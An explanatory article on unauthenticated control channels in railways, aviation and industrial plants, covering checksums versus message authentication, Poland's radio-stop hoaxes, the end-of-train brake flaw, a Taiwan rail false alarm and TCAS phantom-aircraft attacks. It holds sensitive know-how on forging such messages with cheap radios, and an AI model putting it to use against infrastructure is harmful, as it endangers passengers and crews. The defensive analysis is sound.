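# Unauthenticated legacy control channels in infrastructure and their exposure to AI-assisted attack

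## What an unauthenticated control channel is and why so many remain

An unauthenticated control channel is a link whose receiver acts on, or trusts, a message without checking who sent it. Trains, aircraft, ships, power grids, water works and factories depend on such links. Engineers set the protocols for many of them decades ago, when few people outside the operating companies had equipment that could transmit on them. Today anyone who can send a correctly formed message over such a link has much the same power over the receiver as the legitimate sender.

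Many of these links belong to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical processes. A false message that might corrupt a file in an office network can open a valve or trip a circuit breaker in OT. This is why *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), from the US standards agency NIST, ranks human safety first among OT concerns and protection of the process second.

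Messages on these channels are either commands or reports. A command tells a device to act, for example to apply the brakes, open a breaker or write a new value into a controller's memory. A report describes a condition that someone else will act on, such as a ship's position or the level in a tank. MITRE ATT&CK's *Unauthorized Message* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, makes the same distinction.

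A false command does harm directly, within the limits of what the device can do, while a false report does harm by misleading whoever relies on it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Spoof Reporting Message* (2020) describes two uses of false reports. An attacker can make a disturbed process look normal, or can invent a fault to draw operators' attention away from the real one. False reports are also easier to check, because defenders can often compare a reported position or reading with radar or a second sensor. There is no similar comparison for a command to open a valve, so the receiver can at most check whether the command is plausible. MITRE ATT&CK's *Unauthorized Command Message* (2020) lists an attack that used only false commands, in which intruders set off the tornado sirens in Dallas with no tornado nearby. It also lists one that used both, in which a man with a two-way radio sent false data and instructions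 to pumping stations in Maroochy, Australia.

### How a receiver can check a sender

A hypothetical radio link controls a set of valves with messages that each contain three numbers: the device, the action and the setting. The message 7, 2, 40 tells device 7 to open its valve (action 2) to 40 per cent. Noise can garble a number on the way, so the sender adds a checksum, a value that anyone can compute and that detects accidental errors but not forgery. On this link, the checksum is the last two digits of the three numbers' sum, so for this message it is 49. If noise turns the 40 into 48, the receiver calculates 57, which doesn't match the 49 it received, and drops the message.

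Suppose a forger wants to set the valve to 95 per cent. The forger writes 7, 2, 95, adds them to get 104, and attaches the last two digits, 04. The receiver computes the same two digits and opens the valve. Better checksums detect more kinds of noise but are no better at stopping forgery, because every device on the link contains the rule and anybody can apply it.

The link lacks authentication, which is proof that a message came from a permitted sender and was not altered (the second property is also called integrity). The usual tool is a message authentication code, a short tag that only holders of a secret key can compute. The sender feeds the key and the message into a published function and attaches the resulting tag. The receiver, who holds the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the two tags. Changing 40 to 95 in the message changes the tag in a way that nobody without the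 key can predict, so a forger has to guess. A 32-bit tag has 2³² possible values, so a blind guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right.

Repeated guesses improve a forger's chance of finding a valid authentication tag. *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft NIST standard (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024), gives the chance of success as 2^(t−λ) for 2^t tries at a tag of λ bits. About a million tries (2^20) at a 32-bit tag therefore succeed with probability 2^−12, or one in 4,096. For shortened tags, the draft requires a limit on failed checks for each key. It sets a minimum length of 32 bits and asks for a careful risk analysis of anything under 64. Slow channels have some protection because they limit the rate of guessing. At one try a second, a forger working through the possible 32-bit tags for a single message would need about 68 years on average.

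Encryption hides the content of a message from anyone without the key, but it does not by itself prove who sent the message. People often assume that it must. Bellare and Rogaway's *Message Authentication*, a set of teaching notes on cryptography, calls that reasoning "completely wrong" and shows how an attacker could turn an encrypted payment of $100 into one of $900 without learning the key.

The valve link can illustrate the same point. Suppose the sender encrypts each digit by adding a secret random digit and dropping any carry. This gives perfect secrecy if the sender uses new random digits each time. With secret digits 7 and 3, the setting 40 is sent as 13. An attacker who expects a setting of 40 but knows neither secret digit adds 5 to the first digit in transit, changing 13 to 63. The receiver subtracts 7 and 3, again ignoring carries, and reads 90. The checksum does not help, because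 the attacker can shift its first digit in the same way. It then decrypts to 99 instead of 49, and 99 is the correct sum for 7, 2 and 90.

Most control channels need authentication more than secrecy, since it rarely matters if a stranger learns that a valve is at 40 per cent. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, which covers guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued in February 2026, notes that operators can sign messages to prove their origin without encrypting them, and that many operators had thought signing and encryption were the same thing.

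A tag alone does not prevent replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message, tag included, and sends it again later. A receiver that keeps no record of past messages will accept the copy, so a "close" command recorded on Monday still closes the valve on Friday. The remedy is to put a counter or a time inside the tagged message and have the receiver reject any message that is not newer than the last. Both ends must then keep track of this value, and Bellare and Rogaway warn that lost messages can leave them out of sync.

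Shared keys also work poorly when one sender addresses thousands of receivers, because any receiver that can check a tag can also make one. Digital signatures avoid this by using a private key, which the sender keeps for signing, and a public key, which receivers use for checking. *Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems* (2023) treats signatures as secure for such group messages. But they are longer than tags and take more computing, which matters a good deal on legacy control equipment.

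### Why designers left the check out

The receiver at the end of an industrial channel is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. It runs a program that the plant's engineers wrote, and on each pass through a loop it reads the inputs, works out the response and sets the outputs. Stouffer and colleagues put the cycle time of such control loops at milliseconds to minutes. A message that writes a new target level into the PLC's memory changes what the pumps do from the next pass onward.

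The engineers who designed the protocols for these machines assumed that strangers could not reach them. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) reports that most industrial protocols were meant for networks with no outside connection, and *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021) adds that this isolation seemed to make integrity checks unnecessary. That conclusion was reasonable given the assumption, because anyone inside the plant fence could already turn a valve by hand.

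Link capacity was also limited. If each of the four numbers in the toy message, including the checksum, takes 8 bits, the message is 32 bits long, and a 32-bit tag doubles its length. On a hypothetical link that carries 1,000 bits a second, 100 such messages take 3.2 seconds without tags and 6.4 seconds with them. A counter to prevent replay would add to that. Stouffer and colleagues point out that designers gave many OT devices only enough memory and computing power for their industrial task, which may leave none for security functions. Some deadlines are also very tight. Help Net Security cites a standard for electrical substations that allows certain protective messages 3 milliseconds from end to end.

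It is less clear how far this still excuses new equipment. Secure versions of several industrial protocols exist, and many control messages have far more than a few milliseconds to spare. *Machine Learning Based Network Vulnerability Analysis of Industrial Internet of Things* (2019) therefore went too far in claiming that even new installations could not fit encryption into a PLC's millisecond cycles, though the claim is fair for older controllers.

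Key management is another reason these channels remain unauthenticated. Any manufacturer can implement a checksum from its published rule, so a protocol without keys works on the day of installation, whoever made the parts. Using secret keys requires someone to generate them, deliver them to every device, and replace them when a device goes missing, even when the devices come from competing firms. On railways and at sea, this work must also be coordinated across companies and borders.

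Safety engineers had a separate reason to leave out authentication, and it holds up better today than the others. An emergency signal has to work for whoever sees the danger. If a driver spots a blocked track, every train in range should brake, including trains of other companies whose keys the driver's radio has never held. A false stop causes a delay, but people may die if a receiver rejects a genuine stop because a key has expired. Stouffer and colleagues state the general rule for OT: "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Accepting the risk of false stops looked like an excellent trade-off as long as nobody sent them on purpose, but people later did so to trains in Poland.

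### Why the choice lasts

Office computers last three to five years. Stouffer and colleagues estimate that OT equipment typically lasts 10 to 15 years, and sometimes more than 20. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) gives 15 to 25 years for industrial controllers, well past the point at which manufacturers stop supporting them. A plant that has replaced its office computers half a dozen times can therefore still be using a protocol chosen in the 1990s.

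Changing the software on a device in service is also slow. The manufacturer and the operator both have to test an update before it is installed, the operator has to plan the outage days or weeks ahead, and some systems then have to be revalidated before they may run again. For a safety system, a small change to the message format can therefore become a large project.

The hardest obstacle is that the sender and the receiver must both support authentication. If devices last 20 years and owners replace a twentieth of them each year, half the devices still cannot produce a tag ten years after a new standard comes in. A receiver that requires tags will ignore messages from that half, while one that also accepts untagged messages lets a forger leave the tag off. Owners thus pay for new equipment from the first year but get full protection only when the last old sender is gone, and no single owner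 controls that date. *Machine Learning Based Network Vulnerability Analysis of Industrial Internet of Things* reports that operators using BACnet, a standard for controlling heating, lighting and other building systems, almost never use the cryptography in its newer versions because they want their existing devices to keep working.

These channels persist even though secure versions of industrial protocols first became available more than two decades ago, according to CISA, as quoted by MeriTalk. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) gives a later date, 2018, for the secured variant of Modbus, one of the most common protocols. Operators told CISA that cost, complexity and the risk of disruption had kept them from switching. WaterISAC, the US water sector's security clearing house, expects the industry to be working around the insecure protocols for decades (*CISA Releases “Barriers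 to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators*, 2026). Some researchers now take the old equipment as given. Wolleswinkel and Ferrari, for example, look for a form of authentication that legacy devices can tolerate (*Quantifying Control Performance Loss for a Least Significant Bits Authentication Scheme*, 2026).

### How outsiders gained access

The assumption that strangers could not reach the channel failed in two ways, one by radio and one by cable.

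A traditional radio's circuits determine which signals it can produce, so transmitting on a specialised channel used to require that industry's equipment. A software-defined radio is a general-purpose radio whose software shapes its signals. One that costs a few hundred dollars can imitate many kinds of transmitter, and once one person has written the software for a given signal, others can copy it. Not every attack requires one. In 2000, the Maroochy attacker needed only a conventional two-way radio, and simple equipment can still produce simple analogue signals. Software-defined radio made the most difference for digital channels, where the message format had been a real barrier. The sender still has to be within range of the receiver.

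Internet connection removed that limit, because a person can now try controllers on several continents in an afternoon instead of travelling from site to site with a transmitter. Plant owners had good commercial reasons to connect. *Cyber security of OT networks* names remote operation, the analysis of plant data to predict failures, and the spread of cheap networked sensors that share a network with the controllers. Manufacturers meanwhile moved protocols from dedicated serial cables to ordinary office networking, without adding authentication to most of them. Some owners, intentionally or by mistake, left controllers as internet-exposed devices, which anyone on the internet can contact directly. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) scanned the internet for 15 common OT protocols and found a substantial number of devices that still offered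 insecure services, some with flaws that their owners had left unpatched for years after disclosure.

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that uses tools and acts over many steps with little human direction. A user gives it a goal, and the model proposes an action, such as searching for a manual or running a program it has just written. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. If a channel uses a sound message authentication code, the agent has to guess among the same 4.3 billion tags as anyone else, but an unauthenticated channel has no secret to guess. Strangers stayed off such channels because the documentation was obscure, the skills were rare, and finding a receiver within reach took time. An AI agent might reduce all three obstacles.

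## Radio commands that stop trains

On Poland's railways, those obstacles were low long before AI agents existed. The railway decided to introduce radio-stop, a radio signal that makes trains within range brake, after a collision near Otłoczyn killed sixty-seven people in August 1980. A freight train had set off without permission onto a line where a passenger train was coming the other way. According to *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), an article in the Polish rail magazine Z Biegiem Szyn, the dispatchers knew the trains were about to collide but had no way to stop either one.

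### How radio-stop works

The signal contains nothing that identifies its sender, and it stops every train whose radio is working on that channel, as Radio Kielce's *Policja zatrzymała dwóch mężczyzn* explains. This lets a dispatcher stop trains when there is no time to find out which ones are nearby, but anyone else with a suitable transmitter can do the same. Schneier (2023), in *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains*, quotes the security researcher Łukasz Olejnik, who said the necessary equipment could cost as little as $30.

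A false radio-stop signal brings a train to a halt, which is usually the safest state on a railway because the ordinary signals hold back the trains behind it. But if interference drowns out a genuine radio-stop, the train keeps moving, so the system is a last resort that supplements ordinary signalling and cannot replace it.

### August 2023

At about 23:30 on Friday 25 August 2023, someone began sending the radio-stop command around Szczecin, in north-western Poland. More than 20 trains stopped, and traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to CFTS, a Ukrainian transport news site. The railway's radios also played the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. PKP PLK, the state company that runs the tracks, said that passengers had been in no danger and that only the timetable had been affected (Notes from Poland, *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's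 train system*, 2023).

More false signals followed within days. On Sunday morning, one stopped five trains for a few minutes near Łapy, on the Warsaw to Białystok line. Around noon, false signals on another line through Białystok stopped seven trains, by CFTS's count. Brussels Signal's *Polish rail traffic disrupted by rogue radio signal with Russian national anthem* lists further cases near Gdańsk and in Wrocław. By early afternoon on Tuesday 29 August, unauthorised signals had stopped another 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*.

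Police arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, in Białystok on the Sunday and took radio equipment from their homes. The older man was a serving police officer. A court ordered three months' detention for both, and the police dismissed the officer on 31 August, as Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023) reports. The judges found it highly likely that the suspects had committed the offence, which is a test for detaining someone during an investigation. No verdict appears to be public.

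The two men could not have sent all the signals. Białystok is across the country from Szczecin, far beyond the range of a hand-held radio, and TVN24's *Investigation into series of train stoppages* (2023) reports another incident after the arrests. Several people were probably involved, and some may have been copying what they had seen on the news.

Polish officials disagreed publicly about Russia's role. Zbigniew Hoffmann, secretary of a government committee on national security, said he had no doubt that Russia was behind the signals. Stanisław Żaryn, deputy coordinator of the special services, told reporters that Russia wanted to destabilise Poland, but that this was not enough to attribute the incidents to it. The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023) nevertheless attributes to Żaryn an allegation that the saboteurs had acted in support of Russia. The anthem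 is weak evidence of Russian involvement because a prankster could also have played it.

People also disagreed about what to call the incident. CFTS reported that a railway spokeswoman had confirmed a "hacker attack", and The Record called it a hack. Schneier was unconvinced: "Even so, this is being described as a cyberattack." Olejnik pointed out that Polish radio and railway forums had described the signal for years, and that teenagers could send it. The sceptics have the stronger case, at least technically. The sender didn't break into a computer or bypass any protection, and the trains responded as designed. "Cyberattack" wrongly suggests a breach that a software update could close.

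### How common false signals are

The Szczecin incident made news abroad because of the war in Ukraine and the Russian anthem, but false signals were already common in Poland. According to Z Biegiem Szyn, the country's rail regulator, UTK, counted 541 in 2018, 709 in 2019, 537 in 2020, 557 in 2021 and 482 in 2022. The average is about three every two days. UTK classes them as hooliganism, together with throwing stones at trains, but in its report for 2018 it also described thieves using them to stop freight trains and steal fuel and gravel.

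The state accident commission, PKBWK, which also counts genuine uses, recorded 706 radio-stop signals in 2021 and could not identify the sender of 460. Poland's audit office found that from the start of 2012 to the middle of 2017, radio-stop prevented 58 accidents, while PKP PLK logged 1,873 unauthorised signals, about 32 for every accident prevented. The number of false signals rose each year. The auditors complained that the company did little except record the signals and try to trace the senders, and that the railway guards had little success tracing them.

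No comparable official total for the years after 2022 appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the publicity in 2023 led to a lasting rise. Individual cases did continue. On 3 April 2025, officers in Wrocław caught a 57-year-old man trying to stop a train. According to ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, a notice from Poland's internal security agency, he had been halting trains on the city's bridges for more than a year. The agency worked for several months to catch him, with help from the police, military counter-intelligence, the railway guards and the radio regulator. Even a state that is actively searching evidently has difficulty finding someone who transmits briefly and then moves on.

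Poland still uses the radio-stop signal. In July 2024 a passenger train hit a lorry on a level crossing west of Warsaw, and the train's driver died. PKBWK's *Raport Roczny za rok 2024* recommends requiring the dispatcher to send radio-stop if the crossing's warning system fails while a train is approaching. PKP PLK, which is introducing a digital replacement, calls false alarms one of the main flaws of the old radio.

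### The North American end-of-train device

Freight railways in North America use a radio link with a similar weakness, though each command on it is meant for a single train. An end-of-train device on the last car reports brake pressure by radio and can apply the brakes on command. It replaced the caboose, the rear car where crew members used to ride. The head-of-train device in the locomotive displays the reports and sends the commands.

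A pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train, and a drop in pressure applies the brakes on each car. The pressure reading from the last car shows the driver whether the pipe is intact all the way back. If a blockage stops the driver's brake command from travelling down the pipe, the driver can send it by radio instead, and the rear device releases air from its end.

The messages between the two devices carry a checksum instead of authentication, according to CISA's security advisory *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025). As on the valve link, the checksum detects errors caused by noise but doesn't stop forged messages.

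CISA states that a software-defined radio can produce either device's messages. An attacker could therefore also forge the brake pressure shown in the locomotive, although CISA warns only about false brake commands.

### Twenty years of warnings

According to the researcher Neil Smith, someone first reported the flaw in 2005 to the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry body that maintains the protocol. Smith learned of that report only recently. He found the problem independently in 2012 while working with ICS-CERT, a government team that later became part of CISA. By his account in SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, he and ICS-CERT then spent several years trying to persuade the AAR to fix the protocol, but the AAR wanted proof from real railway conditions and not only from a laboratory. Such proof was hard to obtain because a test on a working train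 could be dangerous.

In 2016 a *Boston Review* article based on Smith's findings accused the industry of putting profit before safety. The AAR replied within days that it was inaccurate. Two years later a second researcher, Eric Reuter, discovered the flaw and presented it at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference. Smith says that the AAR again did nothing. He resubmitted his findings in 2024, and CISA published its advisory on 10 July 2025.

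The advisory lists the flaw as CVE-2025-1727 and rates its severity 8.1 out of 10 (7.2 on a newer version of the scale). The flaw affects every version of the protocol, and three manufacturers have confirmed that their devices are affected. The score reflects how easy an attack is and how much damage it could do, but not how likely anyone is to try. CISA judged that an attack on this link is simple and needs no password or mistake by the train's crew, but the attacker has to be within radio range. CISA knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

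The advisory offered railways little they could do immediately. Most of its recommendations are standard for industrial networks, such as using firewalls and keeping equipment off the internet, and neither of these stops a false command sent by radio. Siemens, one of the three manufacturers, told customers that the flaw lay in the shared standard, that nobody planned a software fix for existing devices, and that it had no specific countermeasure to suggest. The remaining option is replacing the equipment, which SecurityWeek, citing an industry estimate, puts at roughly 25,000 devices in locomotives and 45,000 at the rear of trains.

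### How dangerous the flaw is

Smith also claims that someone with equipment costing less than $500 could take control of a train's brakes from far away, cause a derailment by making the brakes fail, or "shut down the entire national railway system". He says some passenger trains carry the same devices.

The AAR disputed Smith's account in 2016 but was less direct in 2025. Five days after the advisory, it issued a statement that neither accepted nor rejected the claim that an outsider could brake a train (reprinted in Luczak, *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory*). The AAR said that next-generation devices would "securely enhance reliability" and that it supported a government project to find weaknesses in equipment.

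Chris Butera, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, made a fuller case against alarm. He told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment, and that widespread attacks would require many people across the country. This is a good answer to the claim about a national shutdown, because a radio message reaches only the trains within range and the US network is enormous.

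Butera's argument is weaker for an attack on a single train. His own agency had rated the attack as simple and had said that a software-defined radio, which anyone can buy, was enough to carry it out. Public roads run beside railway lines for long distances, so getting close enough is not very hard. Knowledge of the protocol was a real barrier in 2012, but Reuter explained the details at a conference in 2018, and an AI agent could also lower this kind of barrier.

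The public evidence falls well short of confirming Smith's worst cases. Researchers have shown that they can forge valid messages, and the device's design implies that it would act on them, but nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a forged command on a moving freight train, let alone a derailment. The AAR had reason to point out this gap, but it could have tested the attack far more easily than Smith, because its members own the trains and could have used a closed track.

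### Taiwan, April 2026

Late on 5 April 2026, during a holiday weekend, the control centre of Taiwan's high-speed railway received an emergency alarm that seemed to come from a maintenance worker's hand-held radio. The centre's system passed the alarm to trains near its source, and their drivers braked by hand. When staff called back, the sender gave contradictory answers and cut the conversation short, according to Taipei Times (2026). The railway company checked its radios, found none missing, and went to the police the next day.

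Police traced the alarm to a 23-year-old student and radio enthusiast. Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted him on 7 October. The prosecutors allege that he impersonated one of the railway's radios out of curiosity about the technology, and they are asking for two years in prison. They also charged a 20-year-old friend with supplying a radio and the settings it needed. In September, the Taiwanese television report *男大生駭無線電害高鐵急停 鐵道局調查結果「抓出3缺失」高鐵：已改善* from SETN had said that the alarm was set off by pressing a button by accident.

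Three trains in service and one empty train stopped. Their delays added up to 48 minutes, according to 張 (2026), *男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統！發緊急訊號釀3列車急煞 檢起訴求刑2年*, an account of the indictment. The Next Web's *A student with a laptop and a radio stopped four high-speed trains* mistakenly reports this total as a 48-minute disruption of the entire network. Normal service resumed 20 minutes after the alarm.

Unlike radio-stop, Taiwan's system tried to keep out unauthorized radios. According to a later Taipei Times (2026) report, one legislator said the student had got through seven layers of verification. But The Next Web reports that the railway had not changed its cryptographic keys in 19 years, and a radio with the right settings evidently passed for a genuine one. Keys left unchanged for that long, on equipment that many people handle, give little more protection than no keys at all. After an inspection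 by Taiwan's Railway Bureau, the railway changed its radios' identity settings and added encrypted identity checks and a system to detect radios that register from an unexpected place.

### Delay, hard braking and distrust

Apart from thefts from Polish freight trains, the only known harm from these incidents is delays, which have mostly been short. Ireneusz Merchel, as head of PKP PLK, said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that the dispatcher and driver talk immediately after a suspicious signal, and if nobody nearby sent it, the trains leave within minutes.

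If each of the 1,873 false signals in the audit office's figures stopped five trains for five minutes, much like the one at Łapy, the total delay would be roughly 780 train-hours over five and a half years. That is 13 to 14 train-hours for each of the 58 accidents that radio-stop prevented, and few people would object to that much delay to prevent an accident. The tradeoff would seem worse if senders persisted, as they did for two and a half hours at Szczecin, or coordinated to block a line carrying military supplies.

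Hard braking is a bigger concern for a long freight train. Its cars have slack between them, so if some brake before others, they run into or pull away from one another. The resulting forces can break a coupling and occasionally push a car off the rails. But freight trains make emergency stops in ordinary service, usually without damage, so one forged command would most likely stop the train, prompt an inspection and block the line. The brake failure that CISA mentions would be much worse, because the train might be unable to stop. Radio-stop's designers could tolerate false signals because these leave the train in a safe state, but that reasoning would not cover a flaw that can disable the brakes.

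Dispatchers' distrust of the signal builds up more slowly. Based on UTK's 557 false signals in 2021 and the 706 uses that PKBWK recorded, a dispatcher who assumed that every radio-stop was false would have been right nearly four times in five, though the two bodies may count differently. Trains still brake when the signal arrives, so distrust matters mainly when the dispatcher decides whether to let them move again. Merchel's procedure relies on finding the sender, so a track worker who sends a genuine alarm and then cannot answer the radio would look like a prankster.

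## False position reports from aircraft and ships

Aircraft and ships report their positions over links as open as those on the railways. Because these messages are reports rather than commands, the harm from a false one depends largely on what else the controllers and crews who receive it can see.

### How ADS-B works

Aircraft broadcast their identity, position, altitude and speed through a system called ADS-B. Each aircraft works out its position from satellite navigation signals, such as GPS, and its transponder sends the data by radio. Aireon, a company that collects these reports by satellite, says they are sent twice a second, so an airliner cruising at 900 km/h moves about 125 metres between reports. Anyone in range can receive them. Ground stations pass them to air traffic controllers, suitably equipped aircraft use them to show nearby traffic on cockpit displays, and hobbyists feed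 them to flight-tracking websites.

Radar relies less than ADS-B on information from the aircraft. Primary radar measures an aircraft's position by bouncing radio waves off it. Secondary radar, which controllers mostly rely on, sends a query and times the transponder's reply. It measures distance and direction itself and takes only the identity and altitude from the aircraft. With ADS-B, where the D stands for "dependent", the aircraft supplies everything, including its position.

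Controllers accept that dependence partly because ADS-B works where radar cannot. A radar needs a site on land, while satellites can pick up ADS-B over oceans, deserts and mountains. NATS, the British air traffic control company, and its Canadian counterpart began using Aireon's satellite service over the North Atlantic in March 2019. NATS's *Six years of Space-Based ADS-B* (2025) cites an independent review that found roughly £2 of value to airlines for every £1 spent.

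ADS-B messages carry a checksum but no authentication. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) states that attackers can therefore inject, alter or suppress messages without detection, except that deletion alone leaves a noticeable gap in the aircraft's track. A slow drift in the reported altitude or position is harder to spot.

### Three faults that look alike

News reports often use "jamming" and "spoofing" loosely for three different faults.

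A jammer transmits noise that drowns out the faint signals from navigation satellites, so an aircraft's receiver can no longer work out its position. The aircraft then broadcasts either no position or one marked as unreliable.

Someone can transmit imitation satellite signals that cause an aircraft's receiver to calculate a plausible but wrong position. The aircraft then broadcasts this position as if it were correct. A single transmitter can affect many aircraft at once because their receivers all use signals from the same satellites.

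The third is a forged broadcast. Satellite navigation works normally, but a transmitter elsewhere sends ADS-B messages about an aircraft that doesn't exist, or using the identity of a real one.

Suppose an airliner is 50 km north of an airport. If someone jams its satellite navigation, its track on the controller's screen stops or degrades. If someone sends its receiver false satellite signals, the track might move to a point 30 km west of the airport, and the crew's navigation display may show the same false position. If someone forges a position broadcast, the crew's display is correct, but the controller sees an extra aircraft or the same one in two places.

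Authenticating the broadcasts would stop only forged reports. An aircraft whose receiver had picked up fake satellite signals would still attach a valid signature to the wrong position. Preventing that would require protecting the satellite signals themselves.

Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation are well documented in routine operations. Aireon's *Observations of trends in GPS anomalies affecting aviation* (2025) reports that their scale and severity had grown significantly over the previous few years. Aireon can see this in the billions of ADS-B messages it collects each day, because aircraft broadcast their GPS receivers' errors in those messages. OPSGROUP, which publishes safety information for flight crews and operators, describes effects that range from inconvenience to the loss of ADS-B tracking and the terrain warning system.

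Researchers have demonstrated forged ADS-B broadcasts mostly in tests. In 2012, Andrei Costin and Aurélien Francillon showed at the Black Hat security conference that a software-defined radio could make a receiver display nonexistent aircraft. The next year, Matthias Schäfer, Vincent Lenders and Ivan Martinovic tested several such attacks with real equipment. Engineers had known for years that the protocol had no authentication, but these experiments showed that attackers could exploit this without a government's budget.

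*On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol* (2013), a survey, rated injecting ghost aircraft as medium severity, and making a real aircraft disappear or impersonating one as high. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes ghost aircraft broadcast from the ground from a real aircraft that broadcasts another's identity. Secondary radar can expose a ghost because no aircraft is at the reported position to reply, but it does not expose a real aircraft using a false identity, because the position it reports is correct.

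### When a false report works like a command

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last safeguard when two aircraft have come too close, and it works independently of air traffic controllers. Equipment on board queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, times the replies to measure distance, and reads the other aircraft's altitude from them. If another aircraft comes near, the crew gets a traffic advisory, a warning to look out for it. If it comes nearer still, they get a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages to coordinate their instructions, with one crew told to climb and the other to descend.

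When TCAS, an aircraft's collision avoidance system, issues a resolution advisory, pilots must follow it immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else, because there is no time to discuss it. But the replies TCAS relies on are not authenticated, so a false reply that triggers an advisory can have nearly the same effect as a false command to the pilot.

*A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) tested how pilots respond to attacks on flight systems. Thirty pilots who were, or had recently been, qualified on the Airbus A320 each flew four trips of about half an hour in a simulator built from two gaming computers. The first trip was for practice. On the other three, the researchers simulated an attack on the instrument landing system (the radio beams that guide an aircraft down to the runway), on TCAS (the collision-avoidance system), and on the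 ground-proximity alarm. The pilots knew that the study was about cyber attacks but not which systems would go wrong or when.

The phantom aircraft on TCAS caused the most trouble. The simulator tried to trigger ten alerts per flight. All but one of the pilots followed the resolution advisories while that function was on, which meant repeated steep climbs and descents. Twenty-six of the 30 eventually stopped TCAS from giving instructions, after an average of 4.5 advisories, and 11 of those switched it off entirely. Two pilots returned to their departure airport according to the paper's results, or four according to its discussion. Twenty-eight thought the attack had made, or might have made, the flight less safe. The pilots who switched TCAS off had a good reason, because it was distracting them from flying, but they also lost its protection against real aircraft.

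The other attacks disrupted flights for less time. Twenty pilots abandoned their first landing because of the false ground alarm, but all except one landed on the second attempt, mostly after switching the alarm off. Twenty-six abandoned their first approach because of the false landing beam, on average about 930 feet above the ground and little more than a minute from touchdown. Most then used another approach method. Every simulated flight ended safely. The researchers estimated that the extra fuel for an abandoned landing and second approach in a Boeing 737 would cost a little over $200 in 2019 prices, and cited a cost of £10,000 to £80,000 for a diversion to another airport.

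The study may understate how well a real crew would cope, because each pilot flew alone, without the colleague who would normally share the work. Of the 30 pilots, 26 said the setup limited them at least somewhat, though all 30 said they would respond to the phantom aircraft in the same way on a real flight. The study also probably overstates how long such an attack could last. Sending phantom aircraft along a whole route would require equipment covering a large area, which Smith and colleagues thought a state was most likely to have. An attack near a single airport would need less equipment.

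*On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) reported a working radio attack on TCAS under controlled conditions. The findings led CISA to publish an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, on 21 January 2025. It describes two flaws. One lets an attacker put non-existent aircraft on cockpit displays and possibly trigger resolution advisories. CISA rated its severity 6.1 out of 10 and had no mitigation for it. The other, rated 8.2, lets an attacker pose as a ground station and turn off resolution advisories. Airlines can remove this flaw by installing a transponder that meets a newer standard or by moving to ACAS X, the successor to TCAS.

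ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS collision-avoidance system, does not solve the problem of phantom aircraft. In simulations by Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, an attacker triggered an alert in 44 per cent of cases overall and 79 per cent at lower altitudes. The alerts moved the aircraft 590 feet up or down on average.

### The phantom aircraft near Washington

CISA's advisory said attackers were unlikely to exploit either flaw outside a laboratory. Less than six weeks later, on the morning of 1 March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington began receiving collision alerts about an aircraft none of them could see. The alerts were especially alarming because an airliner and an army helicopter had collided near the same airport on 29 January, killing 67 people.

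The alerts continued for about three hours. Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, two members of the U.S. House, reported ten resolution advisories and three abandoned landings in a letter (2025). The area normally has fewer than three advisories a month, according to *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, an analysis by Hoag and Sirigu of Aireon. The advisories instructed crews to descend, at a height two pilots put at about 1,200 feet. The crews followed their procedures, and OPSGROUP reports that no aircraft came closer to another than the rules allow.

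Hoag and Sirigu found that the intruder was always at exactly 2,300 feet, regardless of the approaching aircraft's altitude. That ruled out some common causes of false alerts, such as TCAS reacting to the aircraft's own transponder. They thought the signals might have come from something in the air or from a transmitter on the ground "used for testing or spoofing", but they could not tell which from the data.

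The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examined the radio signals and identified a Secret Service anti-drone system at a nearby military site as the source, according to Larsen and Thompson's letter, which cites an FAA briefing. The letter adds that the Secret Service had operated the system outside the limits it had agreed with the FAA and had not given notice. At a Senate hearing in late March, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing the equipment despite an FAA warning about interference. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this account. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. A year later, Reuters still attributed the alerts to the tests (Shepardson, 2026, *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025*).

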